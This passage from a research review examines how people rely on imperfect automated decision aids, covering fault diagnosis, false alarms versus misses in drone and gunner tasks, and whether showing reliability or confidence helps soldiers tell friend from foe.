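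Fourteen students worked by hand throughout, and three other groups of 14 had an aid that diagnosed faults. For one group the aid only displayed its diagnosis, for another it also listed the necessary actions, and for the last it also carried them out once the student confirmed. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over nearly two hours and then got one wrong. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check every diagnosis.

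Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) followed its wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without one, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the aid caused most of the errors.

The share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly among the three aids. It was 43% when the aid gave only a diagnosis, 50% when it also listed actions, and 36% when it also carried them out. With 14 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Similar rates make sense, though, because all three aids made their mistake at the same step, the diagnosis. Once a diagnosis names the cause of a fault, most of the reasoning is already done for the student, even if the diagnosis counts as information automation.

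Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. They spent no more time on each reading than they had when the diagnoses were correct, whereas students who caught the mistake slowed down. The 11 students were still opening the readings out of habit but were probably no longer thinking about what they saw. An armed force that logs whether operators open the supporting data could therefore overestimate how carefully they check it.

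### What seeing an earlier failure did

In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 88 students the most automated aid. It was right about either 5 or 20 faults in a row before the critical mistake. Half of the students also saw it make a mistake at the start of the session.

Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure (20%) followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had (5%). Trust ratings fell after the early failure and recovered slowly over roughly 20 correct diagnoses, but the students who had seen it kept checking. They opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for students who had seen no failure.

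Students were not more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis after a longer run of correct ones. Of the students who had seen no earlier failure, six of 22 followed it after five correct diagnoses and three of 22 after twenty. The numbers are too small to show that errors fell, but they don't support the idea that complacency keeps growing with each success, at least over a couple of hours.

The share of people who followed an aid's first wrong diagnosis varied widely between experiments that used the same simulation. In two experiments with the same aid, 5 of 14 students (36%) followed it after 18 correct diagnoses in the first, and 3 of 22 (14%) did after 20 in the second. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with the simulation in which the figures were 21% and 75%. No single percentage from this work is a good estimate of how often an operator would accept an aid's first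 serious mistake.

Letting trainees experience an aid's failure seems inexpensive and useful, and it probably does more than practice without failures. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey's review, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. Wickens's slides describe a test on 48 people with air traffic control experience. They used an aid for resolving conflicts between aircraft that was perfectly reliable until it recommended a manoeuvre that would have put the aircraft in conflict with another one. Their performance dropped on that first failure despite their experience, but much less for the half who had an extra display of the aircraft's altitudes, which let them see the new conflict.

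### Wrong advice and missing advice

The aid in these experiments gave wrong advice. In a process-control experiment, Wickens and colleagues found that wrong advice did more damage than missing advice. Earlier research on decision aids had not separated the type of failure from how much people expected it. Wickens and colleagues made both failures equally unexpected, so the difference is more likely to come from the type of failure. They recommend that aids show lower confidence when conditions are uncertain.

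People whose advice disappeared could see that they had to diagnose the problem themselves. An operator gets no such cue when an alerting aid misses a target, because the screen looks the same as when there is no target. The finding that missing advice is less harmful therefore doesn't apply to an air-defense operator who relies on an aid to highlight threats.

### Aids that are almost always right

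In *Near-Perfect Automation* (2021), Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, most of them at the US Naval Research Laboratory, had 73 people monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two mistakes, one miss and one false alarm. Of the participants, 34% identified the miss and 67% identified the false alarm. Those who caught the failures looked at the centre feed for longer and returned to it more often.

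All 73 people worked with the automation, so the experiment does not show how many would have found the missed target without it. Trust in the automation fell among people who noticed the failures and rose among those who did not. An unnoticed failure looks like a success to the operator, so the people who most need correction may not find out that the aid was wrong.

A second, simpler aid is one possible safeguard. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested this in simulated air traffic control. Having both aids could help people when the more automated one failed and the simpler one stayed reliable, but could make things worse when both failed. Two military aids that use the same radar data might well fail at the same time.

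Even in these tests, aids fail far more often than a good fielded system might. The most reliable imperfect aid in the studies that Rein and colleagues pooled was 98% correct. Laboratories do not seem to have tested aids that fail once in several thousand decisions. If an aid failed once in 10,000 ten-second trials, a participant would need about 28 hours to complete those trials. Researchers instead put a single failure after a short run of successes, which reproduces the surprise but not the months of experience before it. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that their sessions compressed into hours a process that normally takes months or years.

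If such an aid failed only once in several thousand decisions, its failures would cause few errors even if the operator caught none, and the operator would add almost no protection. But the failure rate may rise, for example if an enemy changes tactics or a sensor degrades. In the invented example, an operator used to a 99% reliable aid catches one failure in ten. If the aid's reliability fell to 60% and the operator did not adjust, overall accuracy would be 61%. An operator who knew the aid's new reliability would reach 79%.

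People may be slow to notice that an aid has become less reliable. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, a 2026 paper, re-analyses an experiment in which 60 people had 100 trials to detect hidden drops of 5 or 10 percentage points in aids that started at 75% or 90% reliability. Over 100 trials, a drop from 90% to 85% raises the expected number of errors from about 10 to 15, but chance alone typically moves the count by about three in either direction. Even someone who recognised every error would need roughly 300 trials to be fairly sure that the aid had got worse.

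## Are false alarms or missed targets more damaging?

Two aids can be equally reliable even though one is prone to false alarms and the other to misses. Designers can usually choose between these patterns by adjusting the alert threshold.

### What the threshold changes

An alerting aid scores the evidence, such as how closely a shape in an image resembles a vehicle, and gives an alert when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed targets, and lowering it does the opposite. Reducing both at once requires better sensors or software.

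The usefulness of the alerts also depends on how rare targets are. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 drone images, 10 of which contain a target, and an aid that flags 90% of the targets and 5% of the other images. It flags 9 targets and about 50 images without one, so only about 15% of its alerts are correct. The next table compares this setting with a higher threshold on the same aid, with the same sensitivity in both rows (d′ is about 2.9).

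| Threshold | Targets flagged | Targets missed | False alarms | Alerts that are true | Unflagged images that have no target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 1 | 50 | 15% | 99.9% |
| High | 6 | 4 | 5 | 55% | 99.6% |

The aid makes 51 errors at the low threshold, which makes it about 95% reliable, and 9 at the high threshold, which makes it about 99% reliable. An aid that never gave an alert would make 10 errors and would also be 99% reliable. When targets are rare, a designer who maximises only reliability may build an aid that misses many of them.

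Joachim Meyer, a human factors researcher, worked out that a rational operator's compliance with alerts should depend only on the share of alerts that are true, while reliance on the aid's silence should depend only on how often that silence is correct. An analyst using the low threshold should therefore double-check every alert but has little reason to look at unflagged images.

On this account, false alarms reduce compliance, meaning that operators respond to alerts late or ignore them, and so do worse on the task the aid supports. Misses reduce reliance. Operators who don't trust the aid to alert them to every target keep looking at the raw data, which takes attention away from their other tasks.

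### Drone pilots and failing gauges

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, tested these predictions in two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated drone through mission legs while searching for targets and watching gauges for system failures. An aid was meant to sound an alert when a system failed. When the aid was unreliable, participants detected system failures less well as false alarms increased, and performed worse on the other tasks as misses increased. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance are relatively independent.

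A follow-up study, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), recorded where pilots looked. The researchers divided 39 student pilots into four groups. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that the researchers rated as 60% reliable. For every ten system failures, the false-alarm-prone aid made three false alarms and one miss, and the miss-prone aid made three misses and one false alarm. The researchers told pilots which kind of error to expect.

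When the pilots were only flying and searching, every group detected all the failures. The aids' errors hurt performance when a failure occurred while the pilot was inspecting a target with the camera. The first three rows of the table cover those busy periods, and the last two cover the quieter ones.

| Measure | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
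| System failures detected | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Average time to respond to a failure | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time from alert to first look at the gauges | – | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Share of looking time spent on the gauges | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Small targets found along the route | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

The delays fit Meyer's account of compliance. Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges as quickly after an alert as pilots with the perfect aid. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took about four times as long to look, then spent several more seconds checking before they responded, even though at least two thirds of the alerts were true.

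The gaze data also fit his account of reliance. Pilots with the miss-prone aid spent more time looking at the gauges than pilots with no aid, but didn't detect more failures. They also found the fewest targets along the route, but this evidence is weak because the differences between the groups were only marginally significant (p = .10).

Unexpectedly, pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid spent about as much time watching the gauges as pilots with no aid, even though the aid alerted them to nearly every failure. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the false alarms had made pilots distrust the aid even when it gave no alert.

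Busy pilots did far worse with either imperfect aid than with no aid. But each pilot faced only ten failures, so the percentages are based on few events.

### Do false alarms also reduce reliance?

The drone experiments could not settle whether false alarms affect reliance, because their measures of the other tasks were not very sensitive. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) ran an experiment to answer this question and reported it in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2007.

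The researchers told the 32 participants, all undergraduates, to treat two tasks as equally important. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred in a box, which gave a continuous measure of how much attention they had to spare. They also watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Two numbers above it, such as 5,500 and 800, meant that the reading had to stay between 4,700 and 6,300. When it left that range, they had to press a key. A failure lasted until the participant responded or the 30-second trial ended.

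After 20 practice trials, each participant did 80 trials, half with a gauge failure. Four groups of eight people had either no aid, a perfect aid, a false-alarm-prone aid, or a miss-prone aid. The last two aids were each 60% reliable. The false-alarm-prone aid gave an alert on all 40 trials with a failure and on 32 of the 40 without one. The miss-prone aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers again told participants which kind of error to expect. They dropped one person in the miss-prone group whose tracking was unusually poor.

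| Measure | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to gauge failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Time to respond, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Time to respond, failures with an alert | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Participants did clearly worse on the gauge task with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the miss-prone aid, and also worse than with no aid. Those with the miss-prone aid did not differ significantly from those with no aid. They responded to true alerts as fast as people with a perfect aid, so misses had not reduced their compliance.

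The researchers measured tracking error in the 5 to 12 seconds before any alert or failure, when participants could rely on the aid's silence. The average error was 182 with the miss-prone aid and 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid, but the difference was not significant. The average was 98 with the perfect aid and 131 with no aid. Their report prints these last two figures the other way round, which contradicts its statement that the perfect aid seemed to help.

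The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users had no reason to look at the gauge until they heard an alert. Yet they tracked significantly worse than people with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance, while misses reduce only reliance.

They offered several explanations. Frequent alerts may be disruptive in themselves. People may also notice false alarms more than misses, and so come to see the aid as prone to errors of all kinds. Or participants may have been looking at the gauge early so that they could judge the next alert faster.

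The design makes it more plausible than in most real jobs that participants looked at the gauge before an alert. The false-alarm-prone aid gave an alert on 72 of 80 trials, so participants knew that one was almost certainly coming within seconds. Looking early could have been sensible preparation, and it would have hurt their tracking even if they trusted the aid when it was silent. The researchers doubted this explanation because these participants responded more slowly, not faster, but the slow responses may only show that the gauge was hard to judge.

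The design may also have made misses look less harmful than they are. A failure that the aid missed stayed on the screen for at least 18 seconds, which gave participants time to find it. They followed the aid on only 5% of its misses, compared with 35% of its false alarms. An operator who has a few seconds to notice an incoming missile can't recover from a miss so easily.

Later experiments found that compliance and reliance are related but differed on how. In a 2009 experiment with aids between 55% and 100% reliable, Stephen Rice found that false alarms reduced compliance a lot and reliance a little, while misses reduced reliance a lot and compliance a little. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler found in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* that the accuracy of the alerts affected reliance, but the accuracy of the silence did not affect compliance. Meyer's distinction therefore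 holds for the main effect of each error, but false alarms seem to affect reliance more consistently than misses affect compliance.

### A gunner who also operates a robot

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory studied the same question in a task closer to combat. The Army was planning a vehicle with a crew of three and no dedicated operator for its ground robot. In a workload model, the gunner appeared to have the most spare capacity, so the researchers tested whether cues from target-recognition software would let one person do the gunner's job and operate the robot.

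*Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, a book chapter from the laboratory, describes an experiment in which 20 students received cues showing the direction of each hostile target. The cues came from a belt of eight small vibrating units, sometimes combined with icons on the screen. They did not mark civilians, whom the participants had to find by themselves. With the cues, participants found more hostile targets and did better on their other tasks. But although the cues were always right, participants noticed fewer civilians when using them, probably because they looked less at the gunner's screen when no cue directed them to it.

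Chen and Terrence then made the cues unreliable in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (2008; journal version 2009). Their 24 participants, also students, made three 15-minute drives along a simulated 4.3 km route with 10 hostile soldiers and 10 civilians. They engaged the soldiers and reported the civilians aloud. They also searched for targets with the robot and answered a question every 33 seconds, which simulated talking with the rest of the crew. In one drive, they only watched the robot's video. In another, the robot drove itself and they also examined still images from its sensors. In the third, they steered it with a joystick.

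Both aids were 60% reliable, and each participant used only one of them. On each drive, the false-alarm-prone aid cued all 10 hostile soldiers and gave 8 false alarms. The miss-prone aid cued 2 of the soldiers, missed the other 8 and gave no false alarms.

In Chen and Terrence's experiment, false alarms were not clearly worse than misses. Averaged over the three drives, participants with the false-alarm-prone aid found 66% of hostile soldiers and 36% of civilians, while those with the miss-prone aid found 55% and 49%. Performance on the robot task was almost the same, at 77% with the false-alarm-prone aid and 76% with the miss-prone aid. Chen and Terrence did not report any of these overall differences as significant.

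The main finding was that the more helpful aid depended on participants' attentional control, the ability to focus attention and switch it between tasks, which they rated in themselves on a 21-item questionnaire. People with low scores found more hostile soldiers with the false-alarm-prone aid, and people with high scores found more with the miss-prone aid (F(1,16) = 7.36, p < .05). The same pattern appeared in the robot task (F(1,16) = 4.80, p < .05).

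Chen and Terrence attribute this to how much each group relied on the cues. Low scorers followed the alerts, which helped when the aid cued every soldier, but with the miss-prone aid they seem to have waited for cues that rarely came. High scorers trusted their own ability to handle several tasks and checked the scene themselves, so they found more soldiers than the miss-prone aid cued. But they also disregarded many true alerts from the false-alarm-prone aid. Both groups reported similar trust in the aid, so trust ratings alone would not have revealed the difference.

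Chen and Terrence suggest that such differences between people could explain why earlier experiments disagreed about the two kinds of error. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Splitting 24 people by aid and attentional control leaves about six in each group. They also reported a significant interaction for finding civilians, but the statistic they give (F(1,16) = 3.60) corresponds to a p-value of about .08, above the .05 threshold. And because everyone in this experiment worked with cues, it can't show whether either aid was worse than no aid.

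Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes later extended the work to several robots in *Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2012). Participants managed a team of ground robots with help from RoboLeader, a software agent that recommended new routes as the battlefield changed. When RoboLeader was always right, it shortened the missions. In a second experiment, its recommendations were either false-alarm-prone or miss-prone, and 60% or 90% reliable. The type of error affected the tasks that involved visual scanning, which were finding targets, editing routes and keeping track of the situation. Attentional control again affected how well people multitasked. Chen and Barnes described the effects as complex and did not say which kind of error was worse in general.

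### Why a designer might still choose more alerts

The evidence that false alarms are worse comes mainly from the gauge experiments by Dixon, Wickens and their colleagues. In another experiment cited in their report, the imperfect aid supported the drone pilots' target search, and false alarms disrupted the other tasks at least as much as misses did. Those results come from one research group, which mostly used aids that were around 60% reliable. At that level, an aid often does more harm than good, whether its errors are false alarms or misses.

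*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reached the opposite conclusion. Student pilots did a tracking task that stood in for flying while they watched a cockpit display for conflicts with other aircraft. As the alerts became more prone to false alarms, pilots complied with them less but tracked better. A setting with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and tracking, and the study concluded that miss-prone systems appear to harm performance. The drop in compliance matches the results of the gauge experiments. The improvement in tracking follows from Meyer's account, because pilots who rarely have to worry about a miss do not need to keep checking the traffic display.

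The two errors also differ in how much harm they do outside the laboratory. In the example of 1,000 images, the low threshold catches three more targets than the high one and produces 45 more false alarms. If the analyst checks every alert and nothing else, the low threshold is better whenever missing a target does more than 15 times as much harm as checking an empty image. That will often be true for a missile launcher. With the low threshold, the analyst has to check 59 images instead of 11, which is still far fewer than 1,000. This reasoning may explain why, as Wickens and colleagues note, designers have generally set thresholds low.

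The calculation changes if the analyst starts ignoring alerts. With the high threshold, an analyst who acts on every true alert finds six targets. With the low threshold, the analyst must act on at least two thirds of the nine true alerts to match that. Participants in the gauge experiment exceeded that rate, responding to 93% of true alerts from the false-alarm-prone aid, though they took about four times as long as people with the perfect aid. Busy drone pilots fell short, detecting only 42% of failures with such an aid. Workload therefore matters as much as the threshold. A low threshold suits an analyst who has time to check alerts, but it can fail to reduce missed targets for a gunner who is also driving a robot.

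These experiments probably understate the problem of false alarms when real targets are rare. Half of the trials in the gauge experiment had a failure, so 56% of the false-alarm-prone aid's alerts were true. In the image example, 15% of alerts are true, and compliance might fall much further. When targets are rare, the aid's silence is nearly always right, even with a high threshold, so operators would seldom catch a miss and would have little reason to become more careful.

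The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the operator does after the alert. If an alert only sends someone to look at an image, a false alarm takes a few seconds of attention. If the alert is a "hostile" label and the operator fires without checking, a false alarm can kill a friendly crew. Participants in the gauge experiment accepted about a third of the false alarms even though they knew the aid gave many. A low threshold is therefore much easier to defend for an aid that searches for possible targets than for one that identifies them as hostile.

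A designer can use more than one threshold. A likelihood alarm, for example, gives a weak warning on weak evidence and a strong one on strong evidence. *Differential Effects of Likelihood Alarm Technology and False-Alarm vs. Miss Prone Automation* (Clark, Peyton and Bustamante, 2009) compared such alarms with ordinary two-state alarms. Its 100 student participants flew a simple drone simulation and decided when to deploy a weapon with the help of an aid that was either false-alarm-prone or miss-prone. They made the most accurate decisions with the likelihood alarm. The cockpit traffic study, however, found no benefit from adding a third alert level to a two-level system.

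## Does showing reliability or confidence help people tell friend from foe?

Researchers have also tried to show the users of combat identification aids how far to trust the aid's replies.

A typical aid has two parts, an interrogator on the soldier's rifle and a transponder on each friendly soldier's helmet. The soldier aims and sends a coded signal. If a friendly transponder answers, the aid shows "friend"; otherwise it shows "unknown". Vehicle-mounted versions work the same way. The aid never identifies an enemy, because enemies have no transponder. "Unknown" may mean an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder has broken or lost power.

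An alternative is blue-force tracking, which maps the positions that friendly units report. Bryant and Smith (2011) compared the two for Canada's defence research agency in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*. Tracking has a similar ambiguity, since an empty spot on the map may hold an enemy or a friend whose last report is out of date.

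### What an "unknown" reply is worth

Suppose that 20% of friendly transponders fail and the aid makes no other mistakes. A soldier moves from an area with 50 enemies and 50 friends to one with 10 enemies and 90 friends.

| | 50 enemies, 50 friends | 10 enemies, 90 friends |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" replies for enemies | 50 | 10 |
| "Unknown" replies for friends | 10 | 18 |
| Chance that "unknown" means an enemy | 83% | 36% |
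| Aid's overall reliability, if "unknown" counts as "enemy" | 90% | 82% |

In general, with h hostile people, f friends and a transponder failure rate of q, the chance that an "unknown" person is hostile is h/(h + qf). Civilians add to the denominator, so forty of them in the first area would lower that chance from 83% to 50%.

The equipment is identical in both areas, so a manufacturer could not print a single number on it that would be right for both. The overall reliability in the last row is also a poor guide. A soldier in the second area who is told that the aid is 82% reliable, and applies that figure to an "unknown" reply, will think an enemy is more than twice as likely as it is.

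Signal detection theory gives the size of the adjustment the soldier should make. To make the fewest errors after an "unknown" reply, the soldier should fire only if the target's appearance is at least β times as likely for an enemy as for a friend, where β is the number of friends among the "unknown" targets divided by the number of enemies. In the first area β is 0.2, so the soldier should fire even at some targets that look more like friends than enemies. In the second it is 1.8, so the target's appearance must be nearly twice as likely for an enemy as for a friend.

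The next table shows the expected errors on the 28 "unknown" targets in the second area, assuming a soldier whose eyesight alone gives a d′ of 1.5.

| Threshold for firing in the second area | Friends shot, of 18 | Enemies missed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged from the first area | 11.3 | 0.3 |
| Halfway to the ideal | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| Ideal | 2.3 | 3.6 |

"Ideal" here treats shooting a friend and missing an enemy as equally bad. By that standard, the ideal soldier in the first area shoots six of the ten friends with broken transponders, which no army would accept. If shooting a friend is five times as bad as missing an enemy, β rises fivefold, to 1 in the first area, and the soldier should fire only at targets that look more like enemies than friends. Any statement about how well people adjust to an aid's reliability therefore depends on how bad each error is assumed to be.

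### Telling shooters how reliable the aid is

In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, the reliability of an identification aid significantly affected soldiers' engagements. Twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition from M16 rifles with an aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable, while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. The goggles also had a significant effect. But the two reliability levels were far apart, and the experiment doesn't show whether people can use a reliability figure to adjust.

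Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009). Their 24 participants did a simulated identification task with and without an aid whose reliability varied, and the researchers told half of them how reliable it was. They measured reliance by how far each person's response bias shifted between the unaided and aided conditions. This measure suits the problem well because a change in what "unknown" means should change how readily a person fires.

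People who knew the reliability adjusted their bias, or readiness to fire, more appropriately than people who had to work it out from experience. This is the main evidence for telling soldiers the figure. However, a change in readiness to fire reduces one kind of error and increases the other. When "unknown" nearly always means an enemy, a well-informed shooter misses fewer enemies but shoots more of the friends whose transponders have failed. The opposite happens when it usually means a friend. Telling soldiers the reliability should reduce total errors, but an army that cares mainly about friendly fire will gain most from it where enemies are few.

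Wang and colleagues also found that people's trust in the aid's replies correlated with both their beliefs about its reliability and their reliance on it, but those beliefs did not correlate with reliance. People can apparently know how reliable an aid is and still not act on that knowledge. With only 24 participants, however, a modest correlation could have gone undetected, so the finding is suggestive at best.

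A reliability figure given in a briefing cannot be updated as the situation changes, so Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in *Beyond Identity*, put the aid's reliability on the display. They showed it as either a pie chart or a random mesh, a scattered pattern whose mix conveys a proportion, and either built it into the symbol for the target's identity or displayed it separately. In the first experiment, participants engaging targets in a combat simulation relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined identity and reliability, and they told friend from enemy better with the mesh than with the pie chart. In the second, participants briefly saw still scenes from the simulation, and differences in how well they told friend from enemy appeared only at the lower levels of reliability. The researchers recommended the integrated mesh.

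The integrated display's advantage makes sense, because someone looking through a sight can take in both facts at a glance. The mesh's advantage over the pie chart is harder to explain, since both formats carried the same information. The pie chart may draw more attention away from the target.

Telling people about an aid's tendencies can also move their judgments towards the aid's. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Hollands described a related Canadian project on automatic target detection. Participants who knew the direction of the software's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. Someone who knows that software marks too many targets would normally do better to discount its marks. Hollands added that people detected targets much better with the software than without it, whichever way it was biased. Motherboard concluded that the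 information had helped soldiers shoot better, which goes further than either of Hollands's statements.

### One figure for the aid, or one for each recommendation

A confidence level attached to each recommendation seems much more useful than a single reliability figure, because people could use it to decide which recommendations to check, and not just how much to check on average.

The usual evidence that showing confidence helps comes from McGuirl and Sarter (2006), who studied pilots dealing with icing in flight. Some pilots knew only the decision aid's overall reliability, while others saw a graph of its current confidence, updated for each case. The pilots with the graph were less prone to automation bias. But Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, point out that the aid was right on 89% of high-confidence trials and only 25%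 of low-confidence ones. Low confidence therefore meant that the advice was probably wrong, and some pilots reported doing the opposite of what the aid advised. This worked on most low-confidence trials but failed on the quarter where the advice was correct.

The icing result shows that people can use a very strong signal, but few real aids would have a setting in which they are usually wrong, because a designer who knew of one would reverse or suppress the advice. Experiments with weaker signals have been less encouraging. In 2017 and 2019, Bartlett and McCarley had people judge whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. An aid gave its certainty as a rating of signal strength, as odds such as 39:1, or as a percentage. None of these formats improved people's use of the aid.

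### Confidence compared with reasons

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft compared showing the aid's confidence with showing its reasoning (transparency). Each of their 131 student participants completed 200 missions, choosing which of two uninhabited vehicles to send. The right choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. It also depended on how much each factor counted in that mission and on conditions such as rain along the route. The aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Participants had 25 seconds to accept its choice or pick the other vehicle, and learned after each mission whether they had been right.

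Every participant did half of the missions with low transparency, seeing only how the recommender weighted the factors. For the other half, graphs also showed the score it had calculated for each vehicle and the conditions it had taken into account. If the recommender had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing.

Separately, 67 of the students saw a confidence label on each recommendation and 64 did not. Half of the recommendations were labeled "highly confident", and 90% of these were right. The rest were labeled "somewhat confident", and 60% of these were right. Participants learned both percentages in training.

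Students who saw confidence labels did no better overall than students without them on any measure, including accuracy, speed and trust. High transparency did help students without labels, who accepted 91% of correct recommendations, compared with 85% under low transparency. They also decided faster and reported less workload when transparency was high.

They had not ignored the labels, as the results for the labelled group show.

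| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Overall accuracy, worked out from the rows above | 82% | 88% |

On the half of missions where advice was labelled "highly confident", people were quicker and more willing to agree with it, so they caught fewer of its errors. On the other half, they were slower and more sceptical, and rejected more good advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft conclude that these effects roughly cancelled out.

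That is probably right, but the labels also had little room to improve accuracy. Both groups had a d′ of about 2.0 for telling right advice from wrong. Under the standard signal detection model, someone with that sensitivity would be right about 87% of the time using one ideal threshold for all missions, and about 89% of the time using the ideal threshold for each label. A comparison between two groups of about 65 people could easily miss a gain of that size, even if everybody used the labels perfectly. A null result here is therefore weak evidence about tasks where the aid's confidence varies more widely.

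The students also shifted their thresholds in the right direction, but not far enough. The ideal response bias c would have been about −0.2 for "somewhat confident" advice and −1.1 for "highly confident" advice. The students averaged −0.23 and −0.53, which is about a third of the ideal shift. This estimate is rough because each student saw only five wrong "highly confident" recommendations in each half of the experiment. Still, the students were 88% accurate on missions with "highly confident" advice, slightly below the 90% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation.

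A student who used the confidence labels ideally would have accepted about half of the wrong "highly confident" recommendations, while students actually accepted 36%. When an aid is usually right, maximising correct decisions is a different goal from minimising commission errors. Confidence labels serve the first goal but work against the second when the aid is confidently wrong, which is a problem for anyone who wants them to reduce automation bias.

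### Does transparency do better against wrong advice?

Transparency improved accuracy almost entirely by leading people to accept good advice. Students without confidence labels rejected 72% of wrong recommendations with low transparency and 73% with high transparency, although the high-transparency graphs contained the evidence of the mistake. In practice trials without the recommender, students had chosen the right vehicle about 83% of the time. Wrong advice therefore seems to have lowered their accuracy by around ten percentage points, and showing them the reasoning barely reduced that loss. The 83% figure may be a little low because the practice trials came first and were few.

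The pattern holds across the research group's other work. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six of the group's experiments on this task. High transparency led people to accept more correct advice, decide faster and report more trust. It did not make them better at rejecting wrong advice, and it made them more inclined to agree in general. The group's *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* is a partial exception. The researchers told participants before each block of trials how reliable the recommender would be. Transparency helped people reject wrong advice only in the low-reliability blocks, where they had a reason to look for mistakes.

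The main effect also appears in the wider literature. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2025 paper, cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency greatly improved accuracy, moderately improved speed, and increased dependence on the automation. The meta-analysis counted confidence ratings as one form of transparency, so its average results don't show which kind of information produced the improvements.

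Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues thought people might study the reasons more carefully if they had asked for them. In two experiments, they let participants choose between low and high transparency on each mission. Participants chose high transparency on only 41% of missions, even though it involved no extra waiting and added very little clutter to the screen. They chose it more often on missions they found difficult, but no more often on missions where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Having the choice did not make them more accurate. The experiments also did not show a reliable accuracy benefit from high transparency itself, although the second experiment's result was close to the group's earlier findings.

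In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants whose trust in the recommender was inappropriate received a message telling them to take their time and check the display. The message did not improve their decisions, but higher transparency did.

### Why the information helps only in part

People tend to move their threshold less than the odds justify, but even a partial adjustment helps. In the friend-or-foe example, moving the threshold halfway to the ideal cuts the number of friends shot by nearly half.

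A more serious problem is that the displayed figure may be wrong. Experimenters can ensure that an aid labeled 90% reliable is right 90% of the time, but an aid in the field has to estimate its own accuracy, and the estimate may leave out whatever is causing its errors. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft warn that automation can miss something and still report high confidence. Combat identification aids are especially prone to this problem because the chance that an "unknown" target is an enemy depends on how many enemies, friends and civilians are nearby, which the transponder system cannot measure. An aid that still displayed 83% after its user had moved to the second area would be worse than one that displayed only "unknown".

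One option is to give the shooter stable facts, such as the transponder failure rate, and have the commander brief the local odds of meeting friend or foe. That avoids false precision, but a soldier under fire would have to combine two numbers, and the displays that Neyedli and colleagues tested were meant to spare people that work.

Reading the information also takes time. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft used two verbal labels instead of percentages to reduce the effort, but acknowledged that people can misunderstand where the boundary between such categories lies. The labels did not slow their students down overall (correct decisions took 11.1 seconds with them and 11.3 without), but the students had 25 seconds per mission and no other task. A soldier looking through a rifle sight has much less time, which is one reason to take the display-format results seriously even though they come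 from few studies.

Confidence information might be more useful when people are busier, however. In 2014, Wiczorek and Manzey found that people doing a second task at the same time performed better with graded alarms than with simple on-off alarms. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft suggest that their own students' lighter workload could explain why they did not benefit, because people who can check every recommendation have little use for advice about which ones to check. Their experiment had no busier group for comparison, so the explanation remains untested on the vehicle task.

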